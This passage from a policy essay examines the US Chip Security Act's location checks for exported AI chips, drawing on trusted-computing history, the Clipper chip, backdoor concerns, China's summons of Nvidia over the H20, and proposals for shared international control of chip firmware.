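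Audits avoid the problem because an inspector only counts the chips and leaves nothing on the machine that somebody could later put to another use. But people can prepare for a visit. The smuggler CNAS describes in Malaysia passed an inspection before shipping the chips to China. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text asked only for "periodic" audits, whereas nuclear inspectors also visit at random or at very short notice. Rehman is right about this, and Commerce could fix it in its regulations.

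Certification comes closer to Owner Override than anything else in the Act. The amendment calls it "attestation", but it has little in common with the cryptographic kind. A company states that all its chips are accounted for. It can lie, though export law penalties are meant to deter it from doing so. Kursawe and Stüble's compromise of the early 2000s worked similarly, since an owner could send a false report and answer for it in court.

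However, foreign companies would find it harder to qualify to vouch for their own chips. American-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries would qualify if they could show that they keep continuous, secure control of the chips, but a foreign company would first have to persuade Commerce that it is reliable. Microsoft might therefore vouch for its own data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian cloud company had to install ping-based location checks. Nvidia's new rule for Fleet Intelligence also applies only to customers outside the United States.

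### What a chip has to reveal

The designers of trusted computing solved one privacy problem well. Every TPM contains a unique key, and if it signed reports with that key, every website could recognise the same PC. The first remedy was a go-between, called a privacy certification authority, that issued temporary keys to each TPM. But the authority knew which keys belonged to which machine and could reveal this to others. In 2004 Ernie Brickell of Intel, Jan Camenisch of IBM and Liqun Chen of Hewlett-Packard published direct anonymous attestation, a method that needs no go-between.

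The TPM first creates a secret number. An issuer, typically the manufacturer, checks that the TPM is genuine and signs the secret without seeing it. When a website later asks for proof, the TPM gives a zero-knowledge proof: a calculation that convinces the website that the TPM holds a signed secret, while revealing neither the secret nor the signature. Along with the proof the TPM sends a pseudonym:

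*pseudonym = base^secret (mod p)*

Here *p* is a large prime, and computing the secret from the pseudonym is impractical. How much a website can learn depends on the base. If the base is random and new for every visit, two visits from the same PC look unrelated. If the base comes from the website's name, the PC has the same pseudonym on every visit to that site and a different one on every other site. A bank can then recognise a customer's machine, but two banks cannot use the pseudonyms to match their records. If somebody extracts a secret from a TPM and publishes it, any website can calculate the matching pseudonym and refuse it.

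In January 2004 the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data-protection authorities, published a working document on trusted computing. The Working Party was concerned about identifiers that would make users traceable, and regarded the newer TPM specification as an improvement. It also feared that the chip might become a de facto standard that people needed to take part in the information society, a problem that anonymity does not address.

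Full anonymity would defeat a location check. The check would show only that some genuine Nvidia chip was near Singapore, so one chip there could respond repeatedly in place of a thousand missing ones. The version with a fixed base looks more promising. Suppose Nvidia issued a separate set of credentials for each shipment, and each month's check used a new base. If 2,400 chips went to a buyer in Malaysia, 2,400 different pseudonyms should respond from near Malaysia that month. A shortfall would show that chips were missing and which buyer had to account for them. The check would not require identifying individual chips, and the server could not track any of them from month to month. This works less well once a buyer resells part of a shipment, and when an investigator finds a chip in Shenzhen, a serial number is more useful than an anonymous credential.

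Huizenga's amendment would instead let Commerce keep a record of the location and current end-user of every exported chip, and require anyone involved in designing, selling or guarding the chips to supply that information. The 2025 bill put that duty only on holders of an export licence or other authorisation. The new wording seems to cover Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence data.

Supporters of location checks reply that a ping discloses very little. It consists of a random number, a signature and a delay, and contains nothing about the customer's model or data. Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the Act, as wanting chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The supporters' reply is a good answer for the ping alone. A rough location reveals far less than the list of running software that a TPM can report, and the location of a rack in a Malaysian data centre reveals little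 about anyone's private life.

That argument is less convincing for the systems around the ping. Fleet Intelligence monitors performance, and Nvidia's 2025 announcement described tracking power use, how busy the chips are and whether their software settings match. A competitor could learn a good deal about a company's training runs from this data. The Commerce Department's record would show where AI computing power is located outside the United States, including in allied countries, at least where the hardware is American.

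The legal protections for this information are thin. The 2025 bill required Commerce to "prioritize confidentiality", but only for the stronger measures that might come later. The amendment adds cybersecurity to that requirement and calls for flexibility in countries with their own privacy or data-localisation laws. It also applies the confidentiality rules of the Export Control Reform Act, which keep companies' information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest. No clause sets a date for deleting the record or limits other government agencies to using it to catch smugglers. Bechtold's alternative to Owner Override was to keep attestations truthful and regulate what recipients did with them, and Congress has taken up the first half of that idea. Rehman would like the record to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future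 AI treaty, but a limit on purpose would prevent that kind of second use.

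## Backdoors, trust in the maker and acceptance abroad

Congress can restrict how officials use a chip's location reports, but a buyer must also trust that the chip does nothing else. In 2003 Schoen credited the German cryptographer Rüdiger Weis with asking how owners could know that security hardware followed its published specification. Anderson thought the word "trusted" was itself a warning. He explained that the US Defense Department defines a trusted component as "one which can break the security policy". In this sense, patients trust even a doctor they dislike, because the doctor can leak their medical records.

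Any component could have an undocumented function. Schoen considered cryptographic hardware a special case because it handles secrets and can leak them unnoticed, for example inside the attestations it signs. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature. A backdoored chip could replace that number with 32 bytes of secret data, encrypted to look random, and a manufacturer that had kept a copy of the chip's signing key could recover the data. A chip that signed one location report an hour could leak about 280 kilobytes a year this way. That is too slow to steal a large AI model, which takes up hundreds of gigabytes, but a single signature could carry the key that decrypts the model. Designers can close this channel with a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, though a chip could still leak information through the timing of its replies.

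Honest mistakes can be just as hard to find. In October 2017 a team led by Czech researchers disclosed that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon, including the TPMs in many laptops, had been generating weak keys for about five years. The keys depended on secret prime numbers. To save time, Infineon's software chose primes with a particular structure, which an attacker could use to work out a private key from the public one. For a key of ordinary length this might cost tens of thousands of dollars. Accredited laboratories had examined the chips and missed the flaw. The researchers found it by studying large numbers of keys the chips had produced. They did not accuse Infineon of sabotage, but a saboteur could have weakened the keys in the same way and disguised the change as an optimisation.

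### The Clipper chip

The US government announced the Clipper chip's backdoor in April 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls with a secret cipher called Skipjack. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split in two, giving one half to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to the Treasury Department, an arrangement known as key escrow. With every call, the chip would transmit the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority could collect both halves of the chip's key, decrypt the call's key and listen.

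Opponents objected that innocent callers would have to trust two agencies to guard everybody's keys, while criminals could buy another product. Manufacturers doubted that foreigners would want phones whose keys the US government held. Outsiders could not check Skipjack because the cipher was secret. The government invited five cryptographers to review it, among them Ernie Brickell, who later helped invent direct anonymous attestation. They found no serious weakness, but critics could not repeat their work.

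In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that callers could cheat the escrow. The receiving chip checked that the caller's chip had sent the escrow data, but the check was only 16 bits long, so a caller could try random values until a fake one passed. The call would still be encrypted, and the police could not decrypt it. Blaze had shown how to keep the government out, so the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* is wrong to describe this as a flaw that allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. The paper is right that only one commercial phone ever included the chip and that political support disappeared.

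### Whether a location check is a backdoor

In early August 2025, days after Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about its chips, the company published a statement in English and Chinese titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote it. Reber declared that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He argued that the Clipper chip had created central weaknesses for adversaries to exploit, and that the mere existence of a government backdoor had undermined users' confidence.

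Reber made an exception for optional software that the user controls. He used it to dismiss a comparison with the "find my phone" feature, and did not otherwise discuss location checks. Nvidia relied on the same distinction that December when it launched the software now called Fleet Intelligence. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* quotes the company as saying that its chips have no "hardware tracking technology". Yet the software uses security features built into the chip, and it no longer fits Reber's exception now that Nvidia is making it a condition of business for some foreign customers.

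In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy writer Dean Ball (2025) considered chips that would examine their own computations to catch malicious uses of AI inside the United States. He argued that this would be at least "a government-mandated security vulnerability" and at worst a backdoor through which the government could watch all AI computing. His example was the wiretap systems that American law requires telephone companies to provide for the police, which Chinese hackers exploited when they broke into the companies' networks in 2024. This is a better warning than Clipper because it concerns a system that people really used.

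Supporters of the Chip Security Act can fairly reply that Ball was describing chips that inspect computations, which a location check does not have to do. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* goes too far when it says the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, because the clause it quotes does not ban them.

### How a report could become a switch

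A location check, unlike a kill switch, does not control whether the chip works. If an owner disconnects a chip that only reports its location, it keeps working, whereas a chip that needs a licence will eventually stop. An owner could therefore test for a licence requirement by disconnecting the chip from the network and waiting, though this would not reveal a hidden command that nobody had yet sent.

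A location check and a requirement for signed approval could share most of their parts. A location check needs a secret key, a connection to the outside and firmware that answers messages. A manufacturer might need to change only the firmware to make the chip require signed approval before it works. For its own chips, Nvidia decides what that firmware is. Since 2014, many of its graphics chips have accepted certain firmware only if Nvidia has signed it. Volunteers who write Nouveau, an open-source driver, complained that they could not run the chips at full speed without signed firmware from the company.

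Nvidia has also openly used this kind of control on a product it had sold. In 2021, when demand from cryptocurrency miners made graphics cards hard for gamers to buy, Nvidia designed the GeForce RTX 3060 to detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The company said the limit relied on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware. Within weeks, it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. The case shows that a chipmaker can slow down a particular kind of computation on a customer's machine and that its own mistake can undo the restriction, although this limit did not shut the card down remotely.

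Attestation could give buyers some protection here. If Nvidia published its firmware's source code and a way to build from it the exact file on the chip, a customer could check the code, calculate the file's hash and compare it with the chip's attestation of what it was running. Attestation would then serve the owner, as Schoen wanted. However, Nvidia also makes the hardware that measures the firmware and holds the signing key, so a buyer who suspects Nvidia of lying would still have to trust Nvidia's hardware. Refusing updates would not solve the problem either, because updates also repair security flaws.

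CNAS (2024) argued that governing chips does not require backdoors, but a customer whose chip stopped working because nobody had renewed its licence might not care that it had no backdoor. In September 2025, a month after Nvidia's statement, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposed building an off-switch into AI chips to guard against theft and diversion.

### Germany, China and the TPM

Anderson raised the foreign buyer's worry at a trusted computing symposium in Berlin in 2003. He imagined that in 2010 a President Clinton might have two red buttons on her desk, one to launch missiles at China and another to turn off every PC there, and asked which the Chinese would fear more. A heckler called out, "What about the button that turns off the PCs in Europe?" Anderson conceded that he was exaggerating slightly, but his concern was dependence, since a government that ran on Windows would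 struggle to switch to Linux during an international crisis.

The German government was uneasy too. Its economics ministry held a conference in Berlin on trusted computing, and Christian Koenig concluded in a legal analysis that the scheme appeared to break European competition law. He objected, among other things, that the TCG's high membership fees kept out small firms and its paid licences put free software at a disadvantage. In 2012 the government published a position paper demanding that owners keep full control of the technology. It wanted manufacturers to deliver devices with the technology switched off, and owners who switched it on to be able to switch it off again.

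In August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden began revealing American surveillance, the newspaper *Die Zeit* reported on internal documents in which German officials judged Windows 8 with TPM 2.0 unsuitable for federal use. The press warned of a backdoor for the US National Security Agency. Germany's information security office, the BSI, denied that it was warning the public against Windows 8 and said that the TPM could make some users safer. But it told federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure that they would lose some control over their operating systems and hardware. It also worried that an unintended error could leave a machine permanently unusable, as a deliberate kill switch would.

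China restricted foreign encryption products, and PC makers often sold computers there with the TPM missing or disabled. Chinese companies built a rival chip, the Trusted Cryptography Module, around national ciphers. The older TPM specification had prescribed particular algorithms, but TPM 2.0 let manufacturers choose among several, including China's SM2, SM3 and SM4. A Chinese firm could then make a TPM that used Chinese ciphers and worked with Windows. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had adopted the older TPM as a standard in 2009. China and Russia were among the countries that voted for TPM 2.0 when ISO adopted it in 2015.

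Such a compromise would be harder for AI chips. The United States lost little by letting Chinese firms make the chip that protects Chinese owners' keys, but a location check is meant to give the US government information about the owner. If the buyer's own government supplied the part that signed the location reports, American officials would have to trust that government not to cover for smugglers.

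### The H20 affair

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, for sale in China under American export limits. The Trump administration stopped the sales in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or gave anyone remote access or control.

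Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the notice in which the regulator gave its reasons. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature. The first claim was true, since Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. The second was partly true. Foster had told Reuters that spring that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and experts consulted by Reuters agreed. But researchers had published only proposals for remote shutdown, and no evidence that the H20 could be shut down that way.

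*China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported the regulator's allegations to readers abroad. The regulator's notice named no expert or study, so it is unclear whether officials had the CNAS or RAND reports in mind. The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* reports that an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV went further, calling the chip unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment, and reminding consumers that they could choose not to buy it.

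Over the next few weeks Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia told suppliers to suspend work on it. In September the regulator told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. China had already used security to exclude an American chipmaker in 2023, when the memory manufacturer Micron failed a security review and Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products.

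Beijing may also have had motives other than security. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* contrasts Washington's hope of keeping China dependent on American AI technology with Beijing's drive for self-reliance, which a security scare would help. American officials had also annoyed Chinese buyers by boasting that the H20 was not advanced. In January 2026, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Nvidia controls the H200's firmware too, so if Beijing had been convinced that Nvidia could shut down Chinese data centres, it would have had little reason to prefer the H200. It seems to have weighed the risk against its need for computing power and its wish to help Chinese chipmakers. By December 2026 Congress was moving to ban the sale of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips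 to China, so Beijing may not get to make the same choice about them.

### Whether buyers would leave

Charles Wessner and Shruti Sharma of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expect the damage to spread beyond China. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, they warn that built-in enforcement could send customers in Asia, the Middle East and Europe to suppliers that seem more neutral. They point to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet partly because of American control over its software. They also say European and Asian firms sold alternatives to Clipper by promising privacy.

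The reaction they describe is easy to understand. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) observes that American policymakers would be outraged if a foreign government put such controls into products that Americans used. The US government acted on that kind of fear in January 2025, when it banned connected cars containing certain Chinese software.

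The CSIS argument is weaker as a forecast of lost sales, though. Wessner and Sharma name no customer who has turned down an American AI chip because of tracking. They expect firms in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit, but no company in those countries sells AI training chips on anything like Nvidia's scale. An air force can choose another jet more easily than a cloud company can replace Nvidia's chips and the software written for them. The warning could still prove right over a decade, especially if Huawei or another Chinese company can supply enough good chips to countries that would rather not depend on Washington. Ball thinks chip controls give adversaries more reason to build their own chips, and that these adversaries will eventually succeed.

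Supporters of verification expect it to increase exports, as CNAS did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* makes that case for the Act, and rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes writing the exchange of verification for exports into the export rules. Buyers in the Gulf have accepted similar terms. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided that both companies met security and reporting requirements.

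Those two companies might otherwise have received no chips. A buyer in a country that can already import them freely has less to gain. The Chip Security Act imposes the checks without promising any buyer an easier licence in return, so the supporters' case depends on what Commerce later decides to allow.

### Open designs, inspection and shared control

Buyers might trust the checks more if Washington and Nvidia did not control them alone. Wessner and Sharma want NIST to review the technology before Congress mandates it. NIST has the expertise, but under the Clipper plan it would have held half of every key. A review by an American agency also may not reassure a foreign government that worries about American access.

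Petrie and colleagues go much further in their plan for chips that states could use to verify an AI treaty. Governments would share design documents and source code, and experts from the other side could question every decision. Inspectors would take some chips apart to see whether they matched the documents, and would monitor the factories that made the key components.

Random sampling could work well against widespread tampering. If a manufacturer had altered one chip in every hundred, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. Recognising the alteration is harder, because Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a malicious change might involve very few of them.

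Owners can also look inside a chip without destroying it, because silicon is transparent to infrared light. In a January 2023 post on his blog, Bunnie Studios, the hardware engineer Andrew Huang estimates that one pixel of such an image covers about 25 logic gates on a chip made with an older process. On newer chips, each pixel covers more gates. Huang thinks the method can rule out that the whole chip has been replaced with a different design, but a small hidden circuit could escape detection. Inspection would therefore make a backdoor riskier and more expensive to hide, but could not prove that none existed.

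Petrie and colleagues also suggest requiring several major states, or a large majority of participating states, to sign any change to the rules a chip enforces, so that no single government could turn a reporting function into a shutdown. This is the most direct answer to Anderson's red button, but it creates another danger if, as Petrie and colleagues also propose, chips stop working without regular updates. If every update needed both American and Chinese signatures, either government could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If a majority were enough, no single state could do this, but the majority could impose a rule on a state that voted against it. Petrie and colleagues also consider a set of computations that chips would always allow, which would limit the harm in both cases.

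Shared control also suits a treaty much better than an export control. The United States and China might accept equal power over chips used to verify a promise both have made. The Chip Security Act, however, is meant to keep chips out of China, so Washington would hardly give Beijing a veto over how it does so. Washington could, though, share control with the countries where the chips are supposed to stay. Malaysia, for example, might have to approve any firmware that changed what chips in its data centres reported or enforced. Malaysian buyers would then have some protection against a unilateral shutdown, while American officials could still learn that a chip had left for Shenzhen.
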